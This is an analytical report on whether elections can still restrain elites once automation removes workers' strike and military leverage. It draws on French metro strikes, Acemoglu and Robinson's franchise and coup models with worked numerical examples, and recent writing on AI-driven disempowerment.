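# Elections as a Check on Elites When Workers Can No Longer Strike Effectively

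## The question: can votes restrain elites when strikes cannot?

In a modern democracy, ordinary people can restrain the powerful by voting and by withholding the work, taxes and wartime military service that rulers and owners need. Scholars have long disagreed about how much the vote's effectiveness depends on that need. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots make the disagreement practical, because a country might one day still hold elections after its people can no longer bring it to a halt.

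Workers in two hypothetical countries begin a general strike, stopping work in most industries at once. In the first country, people run the ports, power stations, lorries and factories. Within days shops run short, firms lose orders, tax receipts fall and ministers invite union leaders to talks. In the second, machines do all of that work, so ships still unload, the lights stay on and ministers can wait as long as they like. Both countries hold an election the following spring, and every adult has a vote.

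The Paris metro already shows, on a small scale, how a strike can stop staffed lines but not automated ones. Unions across France struck on 18 September 2025. *Cross-sector industrial action* (2025), published the day before by the metro's operator, RATP, forecast normal service on lines 1, 4 and 14 and reduced service on every other line, with some down to one train in five. Those three lines are automatic, as Sortiraparis' *Strike on September 18, 2025* (2025) noted, and TribLive reported that traffic on the others largely stopped outside rush hours. During a 2019 strike against a pension reform, only lines 1 and 14 ran, both of them driverless. The Irish Times, in *French transport workers fire ‘opening shot’ against pension reform*, described this as a possible warning of what automation would bring. Line 4, which did not run that day, was driverless by 2025 and ran during the September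 strike.

### The terms

In this report, an elite is a small group whose wealth, office or command of force gives it far more influence than one vote. Elites include owners of large firms, politicians in office, generals and police chiefs, and their interests often clash. Formal power, which economists call de jure power, is power that rules assign, such as the vote or a seat in parliament. Actual power, or de facto power, comes from money, force or organization, regardless of the rules. The franchise is the right to vote, and universal suffrage extends it to nearly all adults.

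Ordinary people have had two kinds of actual power. Workers have labor leverage when they can stop or harm production by withdrawing their work. People have military leverage when rulers need them to fight, or fear that they will. A regiment that refuses to fire on a crowd uses military leverage, a power no constitution grants. Full automation, a hypothetical economy in which machines do all or nearly all work more cheaply than people can, would remove labor leverage almost entirely. If machines also did the fighting, military leverage would disappear too.

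### How a strike exerts pressure

A strike makes it expensive to refuse workers' demands. The employer loses each idle day's output but still owes rent and interest, and some customers who go elsewhere never come back. It can hire replacements, but it has to find and train them, which costs more when the job is harder to learn. A government loses tax revenue when wages and sales stop, and it faces the anger of people who cannot get to work.

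An employer does best to give way to strikers when D is smaller than both L × t and R, where D is the cost of granting their demand, L is the loss on each day of the strike, t is the number of days the employer expects it to last, and R is the cost of replacing the strikers. In an invented example, a port loses €1 million on each idle day and expects a strike of twenty days, so holding out would cost €20 million. Granting the dockers' demand would cost €15 million and replacing them would cost €30 million, so the port gives way.

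Automation weakens strikes in two ways. If cranes that need no dockers keep three quarters of the traffic moving, the same strike costs the port €5 million, and the port can outlast it. If the port can replace the dockers with cranes for €10 million, it will do so rather than pay more than that to settle, even if a strike would stop every ship. The option to buy the cranes therefore weakens the strikers even before any are installed.

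Automation also reduces the tax revenue that a government loses in a strike. Taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task a person can). A government that relies on these taxes loses revenue when people stop earning. Under full automation, its revenue would come from profits, land or sales, and most of it would keep arriving during a strike. Dorrell adds that a government that funded its welfare system from the surplus of a few technology companies might come to listen mainly to them.

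Workers can strike to protect their leverage while they still have it. American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They did not get the ban, but Dorrell reports that they won protections against fully automated equipment. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. Both groups won these protections because employers still needed them.

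Indispensable workers still have to act together. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an undated essay on AI and political power, condenses this into a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

In words, a group has a say in the political order if and only if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work that the state depends on. Medieval peasants grew all the food but lived scattered and could not read, so they rarely managed to exploit their position. Soviet workers could read and lived in cities, but the state watched and censored every channel through which they might have organized. The essay acknowledges that the formula is not a complete theory and leaves out priests, who have held power without fighting or working. It also leaves out the vote. On this account, people with leverage get the vote, but voting by itself adds nothing to their power, which other scholars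 dispute.

### Partial and full automation

The political scientist Boix (2021) distinguished two scenarios in his survey *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. In quasi-automation, AI takes over all work except that of very highly skilled people. In full automation, no firm employs anyone at any stage of production. Boix thought quasi-automation was more likely but gave no date for it.

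Wages can move in opposite directions in the two scenarios. Dorrell cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, and collapse if machines become able to do every task that people can do. Wages can also collapse sooner if automation moves faster than investment in the new machines and businesses that would create work for displaced people.

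Partial automation can also concentrate leverage among a few workers. Line D of Lyon's four-line metro has run without drivers since 1992, and line B switched to unattended trains in June 2022, according to Railway Gazette. During line B's conversion, the traffic controllers struck for an hour a day to demand more staff. In a 2018 statement, *Les régulateurs du métro de Lyon en grève pour la sécurité*, the CGT union claimed that every controller had joined the strike and that the new automatic system would need extra controllers. The union had reason to claim this because it was bargaining for more posts, but later strikes lend it some support.

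Lyon's metro lines A and C, which have drivers, ran normally during the strike of 8 September 2025, while the driverless lines B and D closed early and served only part of their routes, according to Le Bonbon's *Giant TCL strike* (2025). Lyon Mag's *Lyon : aucun métro ne circulera ce jeudi* announced that all four lines would close all day for the national strike on 5 November 2026, although most of the city's trams would run. Neither outlet gave a reason, but one may be that a stalled driverless train has nobody on board to restart it. Le Bonbon's *A strike threatens to paralyze the TCL network in Lyon* (2025), about another strike, reported that insiders expected line D to suffer most because it would lack intervention teams, without whom even a minor breakdown could become difficult.

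The Paris strikes show drivers losing their leverage over some lines, and the Lyon strikes show how much of that leverage can pass to the people who monitor the screens and repair faults. Such a small group can organize more easily than thousands of drivers, but an employer can also buy it off more easily and has a strong incentive to automate its work next.

Workers could lose the leverage of strikes even if they keep their jobs. The economist Alex Imas, whom *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* quotes at length, expects employment to move towards care, teaching, hospitality, crafts and performance, where customers pay for the human being as much as for the service. The essay replies that a strike by podcasters, personal chefs or craft brewers would halt nothing. That is true of those trades, but Imas also lists nurses and childcare workers, and a nurses' strike would disrupt a hospital within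 hours. Even then, the strike would hurt patients and would not affect the owner of an automated factory. It would put pressure on a government only as far as the government cared what patients thought of it, and a democratic government cares largely because patients vote.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No country has come near full automation. Machines have so far changed what people do more than whether they work. By Boix's figures, manufacturing provided over a fifth of jobs in Europe in 1970 and less than a tenth by the mid-2010s, and the share of working-age Americans in routine occupations fell from almost 45% in the mid-1980s to 31% in 2014. Most of the affected workers moved into other jobs, and *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* assumes that every advanced economy is effectively at full employment. The same essay notes that services make up about 80% of the French economy and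 that strikers in the other 20% can still paralyze the country. On this reading, office workers depend on the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers.

French workers kept testing that leverage in the autumn of 2026. The strike that closed Lyon's metro also closed 25 stations in and around Paris, according to Blanvillain's *Grève du 5 novembre* (2026). Later in November, unions called on 5.8 million public employees to stop work over a draft budget that, for a fourth year, froze the rate used to set their pay. Yeni Şafak's *France braces for fresh strikes as unions demand higher public pay* reported that the government ruled out a general rise and offered a review of pay scales, and that the transport minister expected most services to run close to normal. Unlike a factory owner, the state loses little saleable output in a strike, and it saves the strikers' wages, so most of the pressure comes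 from commuters and parents, who will vote in the 2027 presidential election.

Workers can also lose leverage while employers still need them. The legal scholar White (2026) reports in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism* that unions in the United States included more than 30% of non-agricultural workers in the 1940s and 1950s, but now include fewer than 10%, and only about 6% in private firms. Membership alone does not explain the decline of the strike, because Boix puts French union membership at around 10% too. Law accounts for some of the difference. The advocacy article *America Is Overdue for a General Strike* describes the general strike as a people's veto when ballots and legislatures fail to respond, and blames its rarity in the United States partly on the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricts sympathy strikes.

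So people still have labor leverage, unevenly, and the question about votes without strikes concerns a possible future.

### What an election can do to an elite

People who win elections can use their formal power against an elite in four main ways. They can remove officeholders, such as ministers a rich elite has cultivated. They can tax wealth and profits. They can regulate, as twentieth-century governments did when they used antitrust laws to break up monopolies, or as Senator Josh Hawley proposed with a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. They can also appoint independent prosecutors and protect the courts that try rich or well-connected people.

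Votes can restrain elites only if people comply with the results. A defeated president has to leave office, inspectors have to collect taxes, and police officers have to arrest people who may be able to ruin their careers. An election settles who has the right to give such orders, but whether anyone follows them depends partly on who holds actual power.

Owners can also put their assets beyond voters' reach by moving them abroad. Boix argues that owners of assets that can cross borders, such as software, resist democracy less than owners of fixed assets, such as mines, because an elected government has little power over mobile assets. He thinks this helps democracy survive, and it may. But the same mobility makes these owners harder to tax, which is partly why they tolerate elections.

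### Three views

Some scholars hold that votes restrain an elite only when backed by a threat. In one well-known model, elites extended the right to vote to head off revolution, and they respect it as long as violating it would do them serious harm. Several writers on AI conclude that full automation would remove the threat and leave the vote with nothing to back it. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* calls a democracy that no longer needs its voters "a fragile arrangement".

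Others hold that elections can sustain themselves, because losers expect another chance to win and would lose more by fighting than by waiting. Officeholders who fear defeat also respond to new hardship before it turns people against democracy, a process Boix calls re-equilibration. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, similarly expects that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

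The remaining view is that elections will continue and votes will be counted honestly, but elites will make the decisions. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models one way this could happen, in which an elite that needs a majority's approval uses cheap AI persuasion to divide public opinion to its own advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes another, in which democratic bodies remain but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy.

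The views overlap. Boix says re-equilibration depends on politicians who answer to the public, and he warns that the owners of AI may use campaign money and lobbying to drown out the majority.

The disagreement is partly about whether elites gave people the vote out of fear or because rival parties wanted new supporters. It is also about how governments treat voters who could stop nothing by striking, most clearly pensioners. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* ranks retired people as the most powerful group in every Western country. The essay's explanation is that people with jobs and guns prefer to avoid chaos. Someone who believes elections sustain themselves would say pensioners are powerful because they vote, but pensioners' success alone cannot settle which explanation is right. People also disagree about whose wishes policy follows now, while workers can still strike, and about who makes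 a defeated leader leave office.

Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy into dictatorship between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. But almost every democracy in that record, rich or poor, needed its people to work, so the record cannot separate the strength of elections from the strength of the workers who voted in them. Better evidence has to come from places and groups in which the two did not go together, such as states that live on oil revenue and citizens who had the vote but little other power.

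## The case that votes depend on a threat behind them

Election losers often have the money, followers or guns to resist the result, but most of them accept it. Scholars who think that votes depend on a threat argue that the losers accept it because of what they expect to happen if they resist.

### An election as a count of forces

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski defended a minimal definition of democracy as a system in which competitive elections decide who rules. He argued that every society has conflicts that discussion cannot settle, so a vote always authorizes some people to coerce others. He knew of no evidence that people obey a result because they took part in producing it. In his view, they comply because voting is "flexing muscles", and each side can estimate its chances in a war from the count.

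If 100 equally strong and armed citizens vote 60 to 40, the 40 learn that they would probably lose a fight, so they give way without one. The 60 learn that 40 people would resist if the majority cancelled the next election or took too much. A dictator has no such vote count and, Przeworski wrote, needs secret police to find out who would rebel.

He took the idea from older writers. The French mathematician Condorcet wrote in 1785 that people had adopted majority rule less to avoid error than to keep the peace, which required giving authority to those who had the force. Friedrich Engels called ballots "paper stones". In 1921 the British jurist James Bryce reserved the word democracy for states in which about three quarters of the inhabitants were qualified citizens, so that the citizens' physical force roughly matched their voting power. He traced this definition back to Herodotus.

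This argument assumes that the larger side would win a fight. Przeworski acknowledged that votes stop measuring each side's chances once war becomes professional and technical. If one of the 40 losers commands a tank regiment, a 60 to 40 vote no longer shows who would win. He thought elections would still reveal who would mutiny and against what, which is useful to know but does not by itself make a general back down.

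Rich democracies have had professional armies for decades, and election losers there have still mostly accepted defeat. Either they accept it for some reason other than fear, or the majority has kept some other kind of force. Labor leverage is the obvious candidate for that force, since a majority that could not beat an army could still stop the trains and cut off tax revenue.

Fear can also change how people vote. In *Probabilistic Democracy*, Bas and Stone used a statistical model of how voters choose and found that a leader often wins re-election because voters fear the conflict that might follow the leader's defeat. In such a country, the vote count reflects the balance of force only because some voters have already given in to it.

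Przeworski argued that even if each side knew its own strength, the two could not replace elections with a contract dividing everything in proportion, because no contract can cover every eventuality. Whoever held the power to decide the uncovered cases would use it to weaken the other side, until nothing forced him to honor the contract. Elections avoid this by letting that power change hands.

### Why an elite would give away the vote

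The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known model of why a rich elite would give the vote to people who would then tax it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argued that the elite did so because it faced revolt and the vote was the only promise the poor would believe.

In the model, a small rich elite holds all the formal power, and a much larger group of poor people can sometimes use force. Each year, everyone first learns whether there is a crisis, meaning that a revolt would leave the poor something worth having. The elite then decides whether to extend the vote and, if it does not, sets the tax rate. The poor see the elite's decision and choose whether to revolt. In a crisis, a revolt always succeeds and the poor take everything the rich own, but the fighting permanently destroys part of it. In a calm year, a revolt would destroy everything,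 so the poor do not revolt and the rich pay no tax.

Crises pass, and the elite cannot choose when they come. A later article, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001), treats them as recessions, when people who stop work to fight have less income to lose. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher that uses the same theory of redistribution, gives a psychological reason why the danger fades. People revolt after a sharp fall in living standards but gradually get used to the lower standard. Using research on how quickly happiness recovers after bad events, Ova estimates that the opportunity for revolution ends by itself after four to nine years. Ova checks this estimate against four revolutions that succeeded, which is a small and favorable sample.

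During a crisis the elite can offer the poor money, but the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the crisis is over. Economists call this a commitment problem. The vote gets around it by letting voters set the tax. Since most voters are poor, they can keep taxing the rich in calm years, when they could not have threatened anybody.

### A worked example

Suppose total income is 100 a year. Ten rich people receive 60 of it and ninety poor people receive 40. A revolt in a crisis would destroy 40 and leave the poor with 60 a year.

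If the poor have the vote, they tax all income and share the proceeds equally. In the model they choose the highest rate that doesn't make people switch to untaxed work at home, which is 50% in this example. The tax raises 50, of which the ninety poor people receive 45. They also keep 20 of the 40 they earned, so they end up with 65. The rich keep 30 of their own income and get 5 back, so they end up with 35.

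If the rich keep power, they can pay the same transfer only in crises. The poor then receive 65 in a crisis year and 40 in a calm one. The table gives average yearly incomes.

| Arrangement | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without transfers | 40 | 60 |
| Elite rule, transfers in one year out of ten | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Revolt | 60 | 0 |
| Elite rule, transfers in nine years out of ten | 62.5 | 37.5 |
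| Vote, with a 50% tax | 65 | 35 |

When crises come one year in ten, transfers give the poor an average of 42.5. They reject the transfers because they could have 60 by revolting. The rich would lose everything in a revolt, so they extend the vote to the poor and keep 35. When crises come nine years in ten, transfers would give the poor an average of 62.5, which they would accept. But a tax of only about 44% in crisis years gives the poor an average of 60, just enough to prevent a revolt. It leaves the rich with 40, more than the 35 they would keep under democracy.

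These averages treat income in the distant future as equal to income now. People usually care more about the present, and the model allows for that. Let β be the value people put on next year's income relative to this year's, and let q be the chance that any year is a crisis. For poor people deciding in a crisis, transfers alone are then worth

65 − 25 × β × (1 − q)

a year, where 25 is what they lose in each year without a transfer. If β is 1, this gives the 42.5 and 62.5 in the table, and transfers suffice once crises come at least eight years in ten. If β is 0.9, the two values become about 45 and 63, and the cut-off falls slightly, to 78% of years.

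So a poor population that could revolt almost every year is less likely to get the vote than one that could revolt only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested this may be why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, got a welfare state before full democracy. Historians can test that claim only against the details of each case.

The rich might also try to earn trust by paying something even in calm years, knowing that the poor would punish a broken promise at the next crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson examined this possibility in an appendix and found that it lets the elite keep power in more cases, but not when crises are rare. In the example, with β at 0.9 and a crisis one year in ten, the rich would average about 41 a year by keeping such a promise, and about 48 by breaking it and then conceding the vote at the next crisis. With a crisis every other year, they would do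 slightly better by keeping it.

The line between the two outcomes is less clear than the original paper made it. In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), Acemoglu and Robinson revised the proposition that draws it, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction in the *Journal of Politics*. One complication in the example is that poor people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis anyway may accept a transfer now, which the rich would rather pay than extend the vote immediately. With β at 0.9 and a crisis one year in ten, waiting is worth about 54 a year to the poor, so they would still revolt and the rich have to concede the vote at once. With crises three years in ten, waiting is worth nearly 61, and the rich can delay.

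### When a coup pays

Acemoglu and Robinson assumed in their 2000 model that nobody could take the vote back from the poor, so the model doesn't explain how the poor keep it. They dropped that assumption in a 2001 model that allowed for a coup by the rich.

In the example, the rich have 35 a year under democracy, and a coup would restore their untaxed income of 60. The coup leaves them better off only if its lasting damage costs them less than 25 of that 60, or about 42%. If the damage costs them half of their income, they end up with 30 and are better off keeping democracy. If it costs them a tenth, they end up with 54 and are better off with the coup.

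Suppose instead that the rich hold 90 of the 100 and the poor hold 10. Under the same tax, the rich keep 45 and get 5 back, so they have 50 under democracy. A coup leaves them better off if it costs them less than 40 of their 90, or about 44%.

Although the break-even percentage has barely moved, the prize has grown from 25 a year to 40, which leaves room for Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that unequal democracies are fragile. If a coup costs a fixed 30 a year, perhaps because it frightens off foreign lenders, it fails to pay when the rich hold 60 and pays easily when they hold 90. Voters in the 2001 model also choose higher taxes when inequality is greater, which raises the prize further. Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that very unequal countries may swing in and out of democracy, as Argentina did when coups ended its democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. However, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999),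 in the working-paper version of *A Theory of Political Transitions*, found that countries with middling inequality consolidate democracy and redistribute more than either very equal or very unequal ones.

Voters can try to prevent a coup by taxing less, but then they have a commitment problem of their own. Suppose the rich could mount a coup in one year out of ten, and voters cut the tax to zero in those years. The rich would have 60 in the dangerous years and 35 in the rest, an average of 37.5. If a coup would leave them 54, they have no reason to accept the tax cut instead. Voters would have to promise low taxes in safe years as well, when nothing would make them keep the promise.

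The lasting damage in this example is a simplification. In the 2001 model a coup destroys income only in the year when it happens, which makes coups much more attractive. The vote then depends on the chance that the poor will rise again and force the rich to restore it. Suppose that β is 0.9, that a coup wipes out everybody's income for a year, and that the rich must give back the vote at the next crisis. A coup is worth 54 a year to the rich if crises never come, about 42 if they come one year in ten, and about 33 if they come every other year. Democracy gives the rich 35 a year, so they stage a coup in the first two cases but not in the third.

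The threat-based view is strongest in explaining how people keep the vote after winning it. In this model, people win the vote when crises are rare but need frequent crises or some other deterrent to protect it, so a population that had been dangerous only once could get the vote and then be unable to defend it. Anything that reduced what the rich gained from a coup could serve as that deterrent. If workers refused to run the ports and power stations after a coup, for example, the rich would lose part of their income without any fighting.

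The rich need not abolish elections to get what they want. If a coup would cost them a tenth, they would accept any permanent tax of up to 12%. At 12%, they keep 54 and the poor get 46. If a constitutional cap or the owners' ability to move abroad made such a low tax credible, elections could continue with the poor hardly richer than under elite rule. Acemoglu and Robinson later developed a related idea, the captured democracy.

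### What the model assumes and leaves out

The model assumes that members of the elite are identical and agree about taxes, so no faction looks for allies among the poor. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that latent violence helped bring about reform in Britain but doubt that it could have persuaded the elite by itself. Factions also matter for coups, since a factory owner may fear that a general will rob him sooner than voters will. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, a later model, treats military rule as a separate regime and includes coups against a ruling oligarchy. A model with a united elite cannot represent a case where some of the rich might defend elections against the others even though the poor threaten nobody.

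The model also assumes that the poor act as one. The 2000 paper says that revolt poses no free-rider problem because the winners can exclude anyone who stayed home, and it sets aside whether people would each wait for others to move first. Ova addresses that question and concludes that personalized news feeds make revolt less likely, because people with separate feeds can all be angry without knowing that others are too, whereas people in a city square can see that others share their grievance. If Ova is right, actual threats are weaker than the model assumes, and it is harder to explain by fear alone why elections survive.

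In the 2000 model, the rich have no soldiers, so they must concede or lose everything. Granting the vote costs them 25 a year in the example, so they would choose repression if it cost less. Acemoglu and Robinson discussed repression in 2001, and in the working paper they allowed for a country that stays under a repressive regime. The cost of repression therefore matters as much as the cost of a coup, and it depends heavily on whether soldiers will fire on their neighbors.

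Voters in the model tax the rich as heavily as they can, but real voters do so less reliably. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality across many countries, and that inequality tends to rise after democratization in countries that have already moved far from farming. In the example, the vote prevents a revolt only if the poor expect a tax of at least 40%, since anything lower leaves them with less than 60. If they expect 20%, the vote won't prevent one. But at 20% the rich would keep 50, so a coup would benefit them only if it cost less than a sixth of their income. Modest taxes make the vote less effective at preventing a revolt, but they also give the rich less reason to stage a coup.

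Ova holds that the elite redistributes exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires, but his own figures make that hard to believe. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all the income. In 2019 it was about 0.51 before taxes and benefits in both the United States and Finland. After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Unless rich Finns were far more afraid of revolution than rich Americans, something other than fear produced the difference. Parties, unions and voting systems are more likely explanations, though the figures don't show which of them was responsible.

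The people in the model care only about income. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) defend this assumption in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their later book, by quoting J. R. Stephens, a campaigner for the vote, who in 1839 called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". They do not deny that people also have beliefs about democracy, but report that adding such beliefs to the model leaves their conclusions intact unless the beliefs become overriding.

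That exception is broad. Przeworski, whose account of elections relies heavily on force, told the European Center for Populism Studies in *Professor Przeworski* that people place an extraordinarily high value on being able to choose who governs them. A general who shares that value may refuse to join a coup that would make him rich, and soldiers who share it may refuse to follow a general who does join. Such refusals would stop a coup even in a country whose poor had no leverage.

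Women's suffrage does not fit the model well, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge. Votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor, and Acemoglu and Robinson credit the change in Britain mostly to new attitudes towards women. The suffragettes used bombs and arson but never came close to threatening a revolution. So the model does not describe how about half of today's voters got the vote. It could still explain how poor men got theirs, but women's suffrage shows that elites sometimes extend the franchise when they have no revolution to fear.

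Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that everyone calculates correctly, so the rich know how often crises come and what a revolt would cost them. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, asks why rulers give up power when they clearly lose by it and, given their initial advantage, should have been able to prevent the loss. He considers the possibility that many of them blundered. If so, the spread of democracy is weaker evidence of rational fear of revolt than it looks, and a future elite might lose power through its own errors even if it had nothing to fear from the poor.

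Finally, the model contains no courts, civil service or free press, so any attempted coup succeeds. Yet Acemoglu and Robinson recognize that a society can make other promises hard to break, through the separation of powers in the United States constitution, ties to international institutions, and pension systems that governments find difficult to cut. In 2001 they added land reform and mass schooling, which give poor people assets that an elite cannot easily take back. By the same logic, the elite could have bought peace with a secure pension instead of extending the vote.

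Courts could also make a coup more costly by freezing the plotters' bank accounts. In the example, a coup stops being worthwhile for the rich once it costs them 42% of their income, and frozen accounts could account for part of that loss. A defender of the threat-based view would reply that a court order, like an election result, matters only to the extent that people obey it, and that the plotters would be giving bank staff and police officers orders that conflict with the court's.

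## How writers on AI extend that case to full automation

Writers on AI have asked what elites would do if machines did the work and kept order, removing the threats that Acemoglu and Robinson described. They all expect ordinary people to lose power. Some think elections would end, some think elections would continue without deciding much, and some worry mainly about what governments would stop paying for.

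### Owners with more to lose and less to fear

The most direct extension of the theory starts with why democracy spread alongside industry. Factory owners had less reason than landowners to resist elections. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, because a government can divide an estate among the people who farm it and lose little of the harvest. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from public schools, which trained their workers. Refusing elections risked unrest, which hurt factory owners more than landowners because a stoppage in one industry soon held up others.

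Full automation would reverse most of this. People who owned no machines would live on benefits and would have strong reason to vote for higher ones. Owners could no longer claim they had earned their fortunes by working, or that high taxes would discourage other people from working. They would gain nothing from educating the public. Once the public had lost its leverage as workers and soldiers, owners would have little to fear from refusing its demands, provided machines could also put down protests.

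In the last section's example, the rich received 60 of a total income of 100, and the vote cost them 25 a year. Suppose instead that ten rich people own all the machines and receive the whole 100. With the same 50% tax, they keep 50 and get 5 back, so the vote costs them 45. Voters stopped at 50% only because higher rates would have driven people into untaxed work at home. Under full automation nobody has work to leave, so they could set a higher rate. At 90%, the rich keep 10 and get 9 back, so the vote costs them 81.

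That calculation assumes that the machines stay in the country. If owners could move them abroad, voters might not dare to tax more than 10%, and the owners would no longer profit from a coup that cost them a tenth of their income. The argument therefore depends on how easily owners could move AI abroad, which is hard to predict. A company can copy software to another country in minutes and build its next data center there, but it cannot move its existing data centers.

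The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* (2016) applied similar reasoning to robots and self-driving cars. It predicted that automation would destroy the middle class, leaving elites with too much to lose from redistribution and little need for the masses as workers or soldiers. Elites would then either co-opt elections or drop "the pretense of democracy altogether". Its example suggests that elites would co-opt elections where lobbying or threats to leave kept taxes low, and abolish elections where they faced a tax near 90%.

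People who expect a return to dictatorship can also point out that nearly all states of the past five thousand years were dictatorships. But most of those states were poor and agrarian, so their record is weak evidence about a rich, automated one.

### Governments that no longer live on people's work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their argument more on people's economic value than on the threat they pose to those in power. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can affect who holds power by voting or threatening the regime. Governments build schools, roads and fair courts partly because these make people more productive and therefore more taxable. Companies offer high pay and free meals because they need the staff.

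Under full automation, governments would get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their products. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine compare reliance on AI taxes with reliance on oil, which provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and suggest watching for government budgets that begin to resemble those countries' budgets. For example, they expect many parents would still want a human teacher, but the government would have no financial reason to pay one. Governments would also hesitate to tax AI companies to fund a basic income, for fear of falling behind rival countries.

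This argument rests on states no longer depending on their citizens for tax revenue. Policy would worsen first. Schools and benefits would shrink, and people without wages would have to rely on charity. In the longer run, Drago and Laine expect the same incentives to push states towards entrenched authoritarian rule.

The step from the first result to the second is harder than these writers allow, because they list voting among the reasons governments care about people. Automation would remove workers' taxes, and surveillance and armed drones might remove the threat of revolt, but neither would take away people's votes. A minister who closed schools to save money would still lose parents' votes. So something else has to weaken elections before governments can safely neglect voters.

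Drago and Laine accept part of this. They think a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the curse, and that a stable and effective one can override the interests of its elites. But they write in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable". They therefore want to develop AI that works alongside people and keeps them useful for longer, and to spread ownership of AI widely while people are still useful. They also recommend campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and legislatures.

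*The Intelligence Curse* doubts institutions because states compete with one another. It concedes that governments and cultures change slowly and that incentives do not settle everything, but it cites *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states can keep only the institutions that let them compete with rivals. For example, bronze was scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power spread more widely.

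This mechanism does not require a greedy elite. An honest parliament might cut school budgets to pay for data centers because a hostile neighbor had done so. However, bronze and iron changed who could fight, so they are better evidence that military leverage matters than that taxes do. Competition would also have to be fierce enough to make schools and pensions unaffordable in an economy far richer than today's. Drago and Laine correctly reply that wealth has never ended rivalry between states, but rich states have so far paid for both armies and pensions.

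### Elections that no longer steer the government

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to survive and ask how much influence it would still have. They distinguish explicit ways of keeping a government in line with what people want, such as elections, from an implicit one, which is that governments need people to function. People pay the taxes, staff the police and army, and write and interpret the laws. A government cannot push its police officers too far, because they may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Officials also use their own judgment when applying rules.

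Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind may matter more than elections do, and that AI would weaken it in all three areas at once. Their milder scenario could look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Citizens would still vote, but the important decisions would have little connection to voters or even politicians. In the harsher scenario, the state would treat human input as a source of error and delay, and people would live under rules they could not understand.

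This can happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry adopts AI to save money or because other countries have it. The eventual winners might not be a human elite, which separates this argument from the others and makes some remedies look less useful. For instance, limits on campaign donations can restrain a billionaire but do not help with a tax code that no legislator understands.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn against relying on redistribution. If people lived on state payments, the economic leverage that voters once had over the state would be reversed. Pensioners are influential despite living largely on such payments, but their money comes mainly from people who work. Nobody knows whether a whole electorate of pensioners would have the same influence.

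The central claim is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, no one has ever seen a state that did not rely on its people. Ministers have always depended on officials who knew more than they did, yet voters could still dismiss a minister whose policies failed. The loss of control would be much greater if people could no longer tell that a policy had failed without asking another AI system. The argument depends on that stronger condition, and it is unclear how widely AI would have to be adopted for it to hold.

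### Inequality, armies and the fear of revolt

These arguments draw their history from theories of how democracy arose. In *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), von Knebel, then at the Forethought Foundation in Oxford, reviewed those theories and asked which of the causes they identify would outlast large-scale automation. The review separates the causes that produced democracy from those that have sustained it.

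Three causes stand out in the first group. Economic growth reduced inequality, so the rich had less to lose from redistribution. Rulers needed large armies and gave the vote in return for military service. Industry needed educated workers, who gained bargaining power. Von Knebel expects automation to weaken all three, but notes that the evidence on whether AI will increase inequality is inconclusive.

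Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force. The main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi four years later.

Gun ownership is a poor measure of what Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind, though. The elites in their account feared crowds, strikes and mutinies at moments of crisis, which do not require many privately owned guns. The review also describes the reforms in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as elite attempts to prevent unrest, and mentions Earl Grey's wish "to prevent the necessity of revolution" when he introduced Britain's electoral reform. Those cases suggest that fear mattered, even if it was not the only cause.

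The danger from automation depends on which explanation is right. If people got the vote because elites feared revolt, the main danger is cheap surveillance and automated policing. If they got it because of equality and mass armies, democracy could be in trouble even if police were still human and protest was still easy, because owners would have more to lose and generals would need fewer recruits.

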